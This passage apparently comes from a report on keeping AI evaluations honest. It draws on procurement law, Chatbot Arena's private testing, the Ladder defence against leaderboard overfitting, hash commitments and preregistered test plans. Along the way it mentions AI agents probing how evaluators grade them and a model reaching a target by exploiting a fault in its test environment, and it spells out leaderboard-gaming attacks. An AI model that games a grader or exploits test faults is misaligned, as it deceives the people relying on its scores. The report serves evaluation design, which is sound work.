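The evaluator can announce what counts as cheating and the penalty for it without explaining how its monitor detects cheating. But leaving the rule itself vague has a drawback. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that AI agents unsure how the evaluator graded them put much effort into finding out.

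### Proving that sealed items haven't changed

Sealing the items protects the test, but it also shields the evaluator from scrutiny. If an evaluator quietly dropped twenty questions that its favourite model had failed, outsiders would see that the test was shorter but not which questions were missing.

A cryptographic hash lets them check. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, which is 64 characters long for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. The evaluator can use this in four steps:

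1. Put the items, the answers, the grading code and a long random number into one file.
2. Compute the file's hash and publish it, with a date, somewhere the evaluator can't edit later.
3. Run the evaluation.
4. Release the file, so that anyone can recompute the hash and compare.

The random number stops people from guessing the contents. An answer key for ten questions with four options each has only about a million possible versions, so without the random number, a laptop could find the right one in seconds by hashing them all. An evaluator who wants to reuse part of the test can hash each item separately, with its own random number, and release only the retired items.

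A hash can show that the test items haven't changed, but not whether they were any good or who had seen them. It wouldn't have settled the doubts about FrontierMath, because people worried about what OpenAI might do with problems it had paid for. An evaluator could also publish the hashes of five different tests and later open only the one with the most convenient result. To prevent this, the evaluator has to state in advance which file it will use for which evaluation, for instance in a preregistered plan.

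### One bid each, or 27

Procurement rules also bind the supplier, who usually submits one bid by a deadline and can't improve it after the bids are opened. The supplier therefore can't submit five prices, see how each one scores and keep the best. When a buyer holds a new competition among suppliers already on a framework agreement, Italy's 2023 procurement code, as published by the Italian site Bosetti & Gatti, requires them to bid in writing and the buyer to keep the contents secret until the deadline.

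*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that developers on Chatbot Arena could test unreleased models under anonymous labels and publish only the result they liked. The paper combines records of 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. Several of its authors work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in few comparisons. For January to March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, all in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for vision models, for a total of 43. The study found none from academic labs.

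### The best of several noisy scores

Testing many variants raises the best score even if they are all equally good. A leaderboard estimates each model's strength from a limited number of votes, so the same model would score a little differently each time. If the random error has a standard deviation of s, a developer who tests N equally good variants and publishes the highest score gains, on average:

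gain = s × c(N)

Here c(N) is the expected value of the largest of N random draws from a standard bell curve. To estimate s, suppose a model wins about half its votes against opponents of known strength. After 1,000 votes, its share of wins has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. At that win rate, each percentage point corresponds to about 7 rating points, so s is about 11. After 3,000 votes, s is about 6.

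| Variants tested | c(N) | Gain, 1,000 votes each | Gain, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

An experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion* fits this estimate. The researchers submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organisers they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points. Four other models ranked between them. With that much noise, two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time.

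The simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* is less reliable because the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

### Arena's reply and its later policy

LMArena, now called Arena, disputed much of this. It said the simulated gain depended on a spread the researchers had picked arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table, and said this would shrink towards zero as new votes arrive. Arena also pointed out that the margins of the two identical copies overlap, so their scores are no evidence of a real difference. This is true, but a developer who publishes the better of two scores benefits from that noise.

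The two sides also disagree about whether the practice was secret. Arena says that it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer may submit as many variants as it has capacity for, and that Cohere itself had tested nine since the start of 2025.

Arena's best argument is that private testing helps developers find their best model. Real variants do differ. When the researchers submitted two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, one scored 1,097 and the other 1,059, with nine models in between. Suppose the true strengths of a developer's variants also have a standard deviation of 11 points. The best of 27 would then score about 31 points above their average, a gain unavailable to a rival who submits one variant. Half of that gain would be luck and half would be a real advantage at pleasing Arena's voters, which may not carry over to other users.

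Arena has since changed its policy. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), updated in April, still allows several private variants and lets developers withdraw them. But if a score comes from votes cast before the model's release, Arena marks it as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. A developer who wants a score listed at launch must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score.

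Fresh votes work best if they replace the old ones. If Arena added 2,000 fresh votes to the 1,000 used to pick the best of 27 variants, the average gain from luck would fall from 22 points to about 7. If it counted only the fresh votes, that average gain would disappear.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* instead proposes publishing every score and capping private testing, for example at three variants at a time. By the same estimate, going from 27 variants to three would cut the gain from 22 points to 9, so even a strict cap leaves a lot of luck in the score. A cap on simultaneous tests is also easy to get around, because a developer can test three variants, withdraw them and test three more. Publishing every score would expose this repeated testing, and retesting the chosen variant on fresh votes would remove the benefit of it.

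### Every attempt leaks something

Developers also see the questions during private tests. A developer that hosts its own model receives every prompt that Arena's users send to that model. When the researchers at Cohere ran three variants instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Such prompts are useful for training. In another of their experiments, a model fine-tuned without any Arena conversations won 23.5% of its comparisons on a related test, ArenaHard, while one trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model's rating from human voters would rise. The objection is fair, but a fixed set of sealed questions is more like ArenaHard than like Arena's human voting.

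A test item stays sealed only until its first use, unless the evaluator runs the model on its own machines or the developer agrees not to keep the prompts. This is a strong reason to allow few attempts.

Scores leak information too, even when the developer never learns what is in the answer key. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that needs no skill at the task. Suppose a hidden test has 4,000 yes-or-no answers:

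1. Submit many sets of random answers. By luck, about half of them score slightly above 50%.
2. Keep those and throw the rest away.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept sets gave.

Each kept set agrees with the key slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. After 500 random submissions, the majority vote should score about 58% on the hidden test, but it would still score 50% on new questions.

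Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, splits the hidden test in two to protect the final ranking. Participants see their scores on one part during the competition, and Kaggle uses the other part for the final ranking. The split doesn't protect the public ranking, which is based on the scores participants can see. Kaggle also limits how often they can submit.

### The Ladder

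Blum and Hardt's remedy is to tell participants about a new score only when it clearly beats their old one. Their mechanism, the Ladder, works with error rates, so lower is better:

1. The organiser chooses a step size, such as one percentage point.
2. When a submission arrives, the organiser calculates its error rate on the hidden items.
3. If that is more than one step below the best published result, the organiser rounds it to the nearest step and publishes it as the new best.
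4. Otherwise, the organiser publishes the old best again.

| Submission | Error on hidden items | Published |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.3% | 20% |
| 2 | 19.4% | 20% |
| 3 | 18.8% | 19% |
| 4 | 18.2% | 19% |
| 5 | 17.6% | 18% |

Submissions 2 and 4 are improvements, but the participant doesn't find out. With one-point steps, the published figure can improve only about a hundred times, no matter how many submissions arrive. Most attempts therefore reveal very little about the answers.

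With k submissions and n hidden items, the largest error in the published scores grows no faster than the cube root of log(k)/n. On a leaderboard that reports nearly exact scores, the attack can make that error grow in proportion to the square root of k/n. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the cube-root limit by only 1.26, but multiplies the square-root error by 10.

Since a good step size is hard to guess, Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. A new submission has to beat the previous best by one standard error of the difference between them. On 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition with 200 teams, this version produced almost the same rankings as Kaggle. The few swaps in the top ten were not statistically significant. That competition had little overfitting, so the test shows that the Ladder does little harm when entrants compete honestly.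 The evidence that it resists manipulation comes from the proof and from simulated attacks.

Running one Ladder per participant works only if nobody has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of hidden items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A developer with ten accounts would force the organiser to write ten times as many items. AI evaluators therefore need an equivalent of the one-bid-per-supplier rule, and must find out which accounts belong to the same company to apply it.

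### More than one way to be best

Organisers may get some of the Ladder's protection even if they don't deliberately use it. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers are effectively following it when they use a hidden test only to check whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) cite an analysis of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little severe overfitting.

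They doubt that this reassurance extends to leaderboards that report several criteria. Suppose three successive models are tested on two tasks. The first has error rates of 10% and 90%, the second has 40% on both, and the third has 90% and 10%. The second beats the first if the tasks count equally, and the third beats both if only the second task counts. Each model sets a new record under some weighting, so a leaderboard that lets users choose their own weights has to reveal something about all three. Adding more tasks creates many more ways to set a record.

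Allouah and Duchi prove that for any fixed number of criteria, the number of hidden items needed grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, as it does under the Ladder. Once the number of criteria is a large enough multiple of that logarithm, the number needed grows with the square root of the number of submissions, even if the leaderboard names only the winner.

They then attacked four real benchmarks using archived results. They picked two existing models with different strengths and built thousands of "routers", each of which used a random rule to choose which model would answer each question. They submitted these routers, then built a final one by majority vote among those the feedback had favoured. They compared two kinds of feedback. One revealed a router's total score only if it set a new record. The other revealed its score on each task unless an earlier submission was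 at least as good on every task and better on at least one.

The table shows how often the final router was a false winner, meaning that it ranked first on the reused items but not on items held back for checking:

| Benchmark | Total score only | Scores by task |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61.2% | 100% |
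| Average | 48.5% | 95.2% |

The final router never ranked first on the held-back items in any of the 250 trials per benchmark.

The attack used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks, more than any sensible evaluator would accept. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development. Requiring a minimum improvement reduces the number of false winners. With a margin of half a percentage point on HELM Capabilities, they fell to 8.4% with total scores and 66.8% with scores by task, but larger margins start to hide real progress.

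Users need scores by task because a total doesn't show which tasks a model does well, but giving developers those scores after every attempt makes the test unreliable sooner. An evaluator can limit this by publishing the full breakdown once, for the model the developer releases, and giving only a rounded total or no score for private attempts. When somebody will act on the result, it is safest to allow one scored attempt on fresh items, after unlimited practice on a separate public set. The evaluator should also announce when it will allow a second attempt after a crash or a broken task, or developers will use the exceptions to get more tries.

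### Drawing the rule by lot

Italian public buyers can leave part of the scoring rule open until the bids are in and then choose it by lot. Article 54 of the 2023 procurement code applies to lowest-price works and services contracts that are below the EU thresholds and have no definite cross-border interest. For all but the smallest of these, a buyer that receives at least five valid bids must automatically exclude the abnormally low ones. It calculates the cut-off from the bids themselves, using one of the methods in an annex to the code. The buyer can name the method in the tender documents or draw it by lot while evaluating the bids.

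The contract goes to the bidder with the largest discount below the cut-off, so suppliers want to bid just under it, and a group that can predict or move the cut-off has a large advantage. The Prefettura's *Calcolo della soglia di anomalia procedura call center 2024 2025* (2024), from a local office of the interior ministry, lists five bids with discounts of 1%, 17.78%, 29%, 36.27% and 51.11%. Method A first drops the top and bottom tenth of the bids, rounded up, which here is one bid at each end. The other three average 27.68%. If the second bidder had been colluding with another and had offered 28%, the average would have been 31.09%.

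Dropping the highest and lowest bids limits the effect of a single extreme bid, but not of a coordinated group. In a tender with 80 bids, the Italian defence ministry's *Allegato VRO 38 del 13.04.2026* (2026) sets aside eight at each end. A cartel could still shift the average by placing its bids among the remaining 64.

According to the annex, its calculation is meant to stop bidders from working out the parameters in advance. Italy's 2016 code went further by using a draw to choose among five methods. *Codice appalti il calcolo della soglia di anomalia* (2016), from the national builders' association ANCE, likens that system to the "anti-rigging method" the association had long proposed.

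Another method in the current annex, Method C, gets its randomness from the bids. According to Bosetti & Gatti's *Tabella Anomalie*, the buyer first picks a reference discount from a table of past awards. The buyer then sums the bidders' discounts, adds up the digits of that sum, and moves the cut-off down if the result is even and up if it is odd. If only the three middle discounts above counted, they would sum to 83.05, whose digits add up to 16, so the cut-off would move down. If one of those discounts had been 0.01 points higher, the digits would have added up to 17 and the cut-off would have moved up. Nobody can predict the direction without knowing every counted bid to the second decimal, but anyone can check it afterwards.

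A rule like this needs exact drafting. Bosetti & Gatti's *Anomalie e decimali* (2019) explains that before a 2019 reform, rounding the discounts rarely changed the winner. The reform made the cut-off depend on the decimals of the summed discounts, so the old informal rounding was no longer good enough.

The legal texts and the builders' note explain the draw's purpose but don't show that it reduces collusion. A draw among known methods makes it harder for a cartel to plan, but a cartel with enough bids can spread them so that one of its members does well under each method.

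### What a lottery would add to an AI evaluation

An evaluator could choose test items by lottery. It would write 1,000 items and publish a hash of the whole pool. It would also announce a calculation for picking 200 of them from a number it doesn't control, such as the national lottery result on the evening after the submission deadline. The evaluator then couldn't pick questions that suit a favourite or repeat the draw until it liked the outcome.

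The lottery also limits how much leaked questions help a developer. A developer who has obtained 100 items would know half of a fixed 200-item test, but on average only a tenth of a 200-item test drawn from a pool of 1,000. Most of that protection comes from the size of the pool, since the developer would also know only a tenth of a test that used all 1,000 items. The draw also leaves 800 items unused, so they can serve in later rounds.

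Scores are less precise when fewer items are drawn. For a model that solves half the items, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points with 200 items and 1.6 with 1,000. Models in the same round should all be tested on the same draw of items, so that none gets an easier set.

A lottery over weights is a much worse idea. EU law would forbid it in a tender that scores quality, because buyers must publish their weights. It can also rule out the best bid. In the small tender, Supplier 2 is the best choice for a buyer who values a week at €120. Suppose this buyer tries to prevent gaming by drawing lots between formulas that value a week at €75 and €165, which average €120. Supplier 1 wins under the first formula and Supplier 3 under the second, so Supplier 2 can't win. An AI evaluator who drew lots between coding-heavy and safety-heavy weights could likewise rule out a model that is good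 at both, and a developer could ignore one of the two and still win half the time.

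## How can an AI evaluator bind itself before it sees results?

Before it has any results, an evaluator can bind itself by writing down its rules and depositing a dated copy that it can't alter. Scientists call this preregistration. The document binds the evaluator only on the points it settles. The buyer in Telgen and Schotanus's theorems had published its criteria and weights, but could still choose the winner because it had left the price formula open. An AI evaluation leaves even more open, because a bid is a finished document, while a model's score also depends on the prompt, the tools, the number of tries and the money spent on each try.

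### What the document has to settle

An evaluation commitment has to include the same kinds of terms as a tender notice. In it, the evaluator specifies the purpose, the model and its version, the tasks, the prompts and tools, the number of attempts, the budget, the metric and the aggregation rule. The evaluator also states how they will treat refusals, errors and cheating, what the pass mark is, and what follows from each outcome.

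An evaluator can easily set a pass mark without stating what happens if a model misses it. In a tender, the highest score gets the contract, but a safety test has no built-in consequence. Unless the evaluation plan specifies one, the developer can call a failed test informative and release the model anyway.

Suppose a developer wants to release a model, and an outside evaluator has to find out whether it can take over a company's computer network without human help. They agree that the model needs no extra safeguards if it would succeed at fewer than 5% of such tasks. The commitment could look like this:

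| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide whether the developer may release the model without extra safeguards against hacking |
| Model | The exact release version, with its existing safeguards off; any later change to the model requires a new test |
| Tasks | 100 sealed tasks, drawn by lot from a pool of 1,000 |
| Prompt and tools | One fixed prompt and a command line, both tuned on 40 separate practice tasks |
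| Attempts and budget | One attempt per task, up to eight hours and $200 |
| Metric | A task is solved if the model copies a marked file from the main server |
| Aggregation rule | Number of tasks solved out of 100 |
| Cheating | Reaching the file through a fault in the test environment counts as solving the task |
| Refusals and crashes | One repeat with the same settings; after a second, the task is unresolved |
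| Pass | Solved and unresolved tasks together come to 0 or 1 |
| Fail | 2 or more tasks solved |
| Inconclusive | Any other result |
| After a pass | The developer may release the model |
| After a fail | No release until the developer adds safeguards and an outside test shows that they work |
| After an inconclusive result | One repeat on 100 fresh tasks; a second inconclusive result counts as a fail |

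The pass mark comes from the 5% limit. If a model solves none of n randomly drawn tasks, the highest success rate that fits this result at 95% confidence is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 tasks, the limit is 3.0% if the model solves none, 4.7% if it solves one, and 6.2% if it solves two, so the evaluator can allow only one solved task.

Suppose the model has 97 ordinary failures, solves one task, reaches the file on another through a fault in the test environment, and refuses the remaining task twice. An evaluator with no fixed rules could count the last two tasks as failures, report one solution in 100 and pass the model. It could also count both as solutions, report an upper limit of 7.6% and fail the model. Under the commitment, two tasks count as solved and the model fails.

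If the commitment had used METR's rule, which counts cheating as failure, the model would have had one solved task and one unresolved task. The result would have been inconclusive, so the model would have got a second try on fresh tasks. That rule is cautious when the developer wants a high score, but in a test for a dangerous ability, where the developer wants a low score, it makes the model look safer.

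Writing the numbers down early also lets both sides see what they are agreeing to. A model that would solve 5% of all such tasks has only a 3.7% chance of passing on the first try, although the repeat after an inconclusive result could nearly double that. A model that would solve only 1% still has about a 26% chance of failing. A developer might reasonably object to those odds, and should do so before the test. With 300 tasks instead of 100, the evaluator could allow eight solutions under the same 5% limit, and the 1% model would pass more than 99% of the time.

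### What current guidance asks for

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) has the fullest list of things to settle in advance. The paper describes a common format for reporting AI evaluations and includes a checklist drawn from 52 papers on evaluation practice. Evaluators who follow the checklist register one plan before they build the test and another before they run it. The first plan states what the test will measure and how its makers will choose the tasks. The second sets out the hypotheses, thresholds, decision rules and permitted deviations.

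Other items on the checklist would have settled disputes described in earlier sections. Evaluators should say how they will classify refusals, malformed answers and partial answers, and which results would lead to which actions, such as releasing a model or holding it back. They should write down the scores they expect and commit to the comparisons and subgroups they will report. If they depart from the plan during the run, they should record when and why. The checklist also covers publishing a hash of a plan that has to stay private.

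Evaluators often need to adjust prompts before a model shows what it can do, but if they adjust them on the items they later report, the score comes out too high. In its July 2026 guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests splitting the items three ways, with two to five for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the reported result. The evaluator shouldn't look at the last set during tuning, and should record every setting it tried and dropped.

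The guidance mentions preregistration only briefly, in a glossary entry that calls it best practice. The definition includes approving the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before work on the model begins. A draft report is useful because its empty tables show which comparisons the evaluator means to publish. But the definition doesn't mention publishing the plan or depositing it with anyone else, so an evaluator could satisfy it with a file that no outsider ever sees.

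Few evaluators seem to publish such plans. Reuel and colleagues applied their format to 635 benchmarks, and none had a link in the preregistration field. Some may still have been preregistered, since most of the data came automatically from existing databases, which may not record such links. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of its fields filled in. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers evaluators a protocol for preregistration and reporting. A funding pitch for a related tool, *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, puts the adoption of commitments that outsiders can check at close to zero. Its author has an interest in reporting low adoption, but the data from the 635 benchmarks also suggests that adoption is low.

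### Committing before the model exists

Research that uses AI models as measuring instruments provides the best test of precommitment in this field. A social scientist who has a model label thousands of texts could reword the prompt until the labels support the desired conclusion. This is a form of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. Ordinary preregistration offers little protection because the model is already available, so the researcher can try many prompts before registering one.

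In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that researchers settle their procedure on current models, then register it with a rule for which future models qualify. The researchers then run the procedure on the first qualifying model released. They can't tune their prompts to that model before registering because it doesn't exist yet.

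They tried this on two tasks where they knew there was nothing to find. In one, a model judged whether each of 100 peer reviews was written by a person or by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the right answer was always "a person". In the other, a model compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day really did have fewer about half the time.

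Thomas and colleagues ran 14 earlier models on both tasks under 11 configurations, which varied the prompt's wording, the randomness of the output and the number of items per prompt. Some wordings pushed the model towards the false conclusion. They registered the protocol on 25 March 2026 and then ran six models released later. The first, Grok 4.20, came out on 31 March.

| Test | What counted as a false finding | Configurations that produced one | No longer did on the next model |
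|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews, all models | At least 3% labelled as AI | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries, all models | Second day judged lower in at least 53% of pairs | 44 | 32 (73%) |
| Registered test, both tasks | As above | 7 | 6 |

The threshold for the diaries was low. A model guessing at random would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues note that a conventional significance test would require 59%, which only two of the diary results in their table reached. Many of the 44 "successes" may therefore have been noise, which wouldn't carry over to the next model.

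Their full table allows a fairer comparison. About a quarter of all valid diary results crossed the 53% line, whatever the configuration. Configurations that had crossed it on one model crossed it on the next model 27% of the time, so choosing one on past results gained the researcher almost nothing. The search did help on the peer reviews, where configurations that had worked once worked again 26% of the time, against about 12% for all configurations.

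Committing in advance therefore removed much of the benefit of searching through configurations, but it didn't make the measurement more accurate. A researcher free to search all 11 configurations would have found at least one that gave a false finding for four of the six later models.

The drawbacks were small. In a simulation with real effects of known size, tests on the next model detected the effects about as often as repeat tests on the same model. A researcher who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of about ten days for the next qualifying model.

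A benchmark organiser could copy this protocol almost unchanged by fixing the test now and applying it to the models released next. A laboratory testing its own model can't, because it has the model well before release. It could run the test in private and then register a plan that suits the result, so a registration date before the release date wouldn't show that the plan came before the result. Somebody else has to withhold the tasks until the laboratory has registered its plan.

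### A sealed and registered audit

Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, combine registration with sealed scoring. Their audit of AI research agents checks, among other things, whether an agent needed its experiments to reach its result or whether a similar agent could have got as far from the starting information alone.

The registration, made before the agent runs, fixes the task, the model, the tools, the budget, the baseline, the rules for stopping and for choosing the final output, and the statistical analysis. The scores stay sealed until the agent has committed to an output. Each audit also receives a fixed allowance for statistical error, and an abandoned audit still uses up its share. This deals with a weakness of simpler plans, which an evaluator can quietly restart until the result looks right.

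Ning and colleagues ran the audit on two real datasets, one about yacht hulls and one about radar signals. For each dataset, they gave 96 fresh agents the starting information but no experimental results, and none matched the original agent's score. The formula from the worked example, with an error allowance of 1% instead of 5%, gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.01^(1/96), or 4.7%, just under the 5% maximum they had registered.

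A further test asked whether truthful feedback from experiments improved the agents' results. Agents with truthful feedback reached the target in 9 of 30 runs on the yacht data and 16 of 30 on the radar data, while agents without it never did. The registered rules also set other conditions for success, including a wide safety margin and a separate check of the comparison. Neither dataset met all of them, so Ning and colleagues reported both as inconclusive. An evaluator who wrote the rules after seeing these results would have been tempted to make them easier to meet.

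The audits were also cheap. Two others in the paper, on simpler controlled tasks, cost $54 and $61 in model use. But the researchers ran everything themselves and issued no formal certificate, although their protocol requires an independent authority to approve the question, hold the sealed test and countersign the record.

### Who can complain?

In a tender, much of the enforcement comes from losing bidders, who can see the buyer's reasons and go to court. A developer who thinks a benchmark's organiser has bent the rules can publish a complaint, as the Cohere researchers and their co-authors did about Chatbot Arena, but usually has no legal right to see the records or demand a new ranking.

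The problem is worse when a laboratory tests its own model for dangerous abilities. The laboratory writes the test, supplies the model and decides what the result means, so it is both buyer and bidder. If the laboratory relaxes the pass mark, there is no rival who loses a contract and complains, and the people a dangerous model could harm don't know the mark was changed.

Governments have long experience with organisations that grade themselves. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) examines American laws on public performance and procurement, and concludes that AI evaluation needs independence and money above all. A 1993 act required federal agencies to set goals, measure their results and report them, which is a kind of precommitment, but agencies learned to choose goals they could reliably meet.

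The Social Security Administration aimed in 2023 to process new disability claims in 164 days on average. It took 218 days, then set its 2025 target at 215. The Department of Homeland Security reported that a system for identifying suspicious travellers and cargo had beaten its target on every measure. The measures included uptime and the value of the drugs the system helped to seize, but not its accuracy or false alarm rate.

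These agencies announced their goals in advance and reported against them, so they would have satisfied a rule that requires only a published commitment. Public buyers can also choose bad criteria, but they bear the consequences of a poor purchase. A laboratory can benefit from setting itself an easy safety test, because passing it allows the laboratory to release its model.

### Registries and outside evaluators

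An outside registry is an easy way to establish a plan's date. It also makes it harder for a laboratory to register ten different plans and later show only the convenient one. According to Thomas and colleagues, the registry AsPredicted blocks nearly identical submissions, and another, OSF, makes every plan public after a set period.

No registry checks whether the evaluator followed the plan, so readers would have to, and published results rarely give them enough detail. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length. Where a developer and an outsider had both published a model's results on the same benchmark, the outsiders reported 16.6% of these settings on average and the developers reported none.

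An independent evaluator can do more, because it can hold the sealed tasks, run the test and keep the logs. But it depends on the company it is judging for access to the model, and often for money. METR needed OpenAI's approval before it could publish its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol. Ho and colleagues open with a more extreme case, in which a law school nearly signed a licence that banned any "test or review" of the AI product it covered. The company dropped the clause after last-minute negotiations.

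Ho and colleagues also cite evidence that independent audits are more truthful. That evidence comes from an experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues ran with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, and it supports a narrower claim. Every factory already had an outside auditor, but auditors whom the factories chose and paid often reported pollution as just below the legal limit. Auditors whom the researchers assigned at random, paid from a common fund and spot-checked reported much more accurately. An AI evaluator can therefore be a separate company and still lack independence if the developer it evaluates chooses and pays it.

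### The state laws

Three American states have passed laws requiring large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, which describe how a company tests for serious dangers and what it will do about them. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of that year.

These laws give a published commitment some legal force. In California, a developer may not make materially false statements about whether it follows its own framework, and the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that fines in New York reach $1 million for a first violation and that the law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum first fine is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue, so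 bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent.

Nobody outside the company is in the position of a losing bidder. In California, only the attorney general can bring a case, and that office doesn't automatically receive the evaluation logs. Whistleblowers, whom the state protects, may be the closest substitute for a losing bidder, since employees can see when a test changed after the results came in.

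The developer also writes the framework, and can name a danger and a threshold without specifying the prompts, the number of attempts or how cheating will be treated. Similarly, a tender notice that gave criteria but no evaluation method left the Flemish Region free to grade quality on a three-step scale that bidders had never seen. A Californian developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could move a threshold after seeing a result and explain the change later.

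Developers could close much of this gap themselves by having the framework refer to a dated test plan like the one in the worked example. The attorney general could then compare the logs with that plan. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, asks developers to disclose how their results inform decisions. A report written to that standard would be easier to check against a plan, but developers would still have to write the plan.

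Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits start in 2028. An auditor with access to internal records could compare the date of a plan with the dates of the test runs, which no outsider can do today. How much this achieves will depend on who picks and pays the auditors, as it did in Gujarat, and on what they check, because a company can fully comply with a weak framework.

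### The buyer's contract

A customer can make the commitment part of a contract, which none of these substitutes allows. A hospital or ministry buying an AI system could attach the test plan to the tender and make payment depend on the system passing. The buyer would then have a legal right to the test and a reason to insist on it. If the buyer changed the test to suit a favourite, a losing bidder could sue.

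Ho and colleagues argue that American procurement law already supports most of this. Federal buyers may inspect and test what they buy, require a trial version before committing to the full purchase, and make the supplier provide evidence of quality. Under current guidance on buying AI, agencies should write contracts that allow continuous monitoring and independent evaluation. Ho and colleagues want Congress or the White House budget office to go further and declare no-testing clauses unenforceable for systems that affect people's rights or safety.

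Many buyers lack the staff to use these powers. Fewer than five of the US Treasury's more than 100,000 employees work full time on evaluation. A federal office that had completed over 120 evaluations for other agencies since 2015 no longer exists. The guidance on buying AI isn't a statute, so a new administration can withdraw it. A contract also covers only the buyer's own use, so a ministry that tests a model for handling benefit claims learns little about whether the same model could help someone break into a network.

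## What can fixed criteria not prevent, and when should they change?

Readers can use a dated plan to check whether an evaluator kept to its rules, but not whether the rules were fair or measured the right thing. An evaluator that finds a mistake in its rules must either break its commitment or publish a score it no longer believes.

### Criteria written for a favourite

A buyer can favour a supplier before the tender opens by requiring something that only this supplier can offer, which procurement writers call a tailored specification. In the 1980s the Irish town of Dundalk invited bids for a water supply scheme and required pipes certified to a particular Irish standard. Only one manufacturer, an Irish one, held the certificate. A contractor that had offered Spanish pipes learned that its bid had no chance without the certificate. In *Commission v Ireland* (1988), the European Court of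 Justice ruled against Ireland because the council could have accepted equivalent pipes and checked their quality.

The council had published the clause and applied it to everyone, so a rule about timing would not have prevented it. EU law therefore also regulates what a specification may contain. The 2014 directive restricts specifications that name a brand or an origin and forbids buyers from designing a tender with the intention of unduly favouring one supplier. Intention is hard to prove, since a hospital that asks for an unusual feature may need it.

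Benchmark makers can tailor a test through their choice of questions. *The Benchmark Ceiling* models a company's influence as a change in the weight of each item:

weight of item = original weight + λ × company's effort × fit

The fit is positive if the item suits the company's strengths, and λ measures how open the benchmark's design is to influence. According to the paper, companies will probably try less to influence the weights than to influence which items enter the benchmark and when its makers retire the unfavourable ones.

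A small change in a test's mix of questions can change which model ranks first. Suppose a test has 50 algebra and 50 geometry questions. Model X solves 80% of the algebra and 50% of the geometry, and model Y solves 60% and 74%, so Y leads 67 to 65. If the makers replace ten geometry questions with algebra, X leads 68 to 65.6. X would still win if the makers published a hash of the new test a year in advance.

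Suppliers can read a tailored specification and complain before they bid. Sealing test items prevents memorisation, but it also keeps developers from seeing whether the items are tailored. *The Benchmark Ceiling* suggests publishing the item writers' credentials, the methodology and how the benchmark is governed.

### What OpenAI owned

The OpenAI-funded mathematics benchmark FrontierMath shows how much a funder can control. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's models, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else and its consent to reveal who had paid.

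According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the post that made the complaint public, the mathematicians who wrote the problems signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to discuss the problems by email. Nobody had actively told them about OpenAI's funding. Epoch has since admitted that its agreement allowed it to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor.

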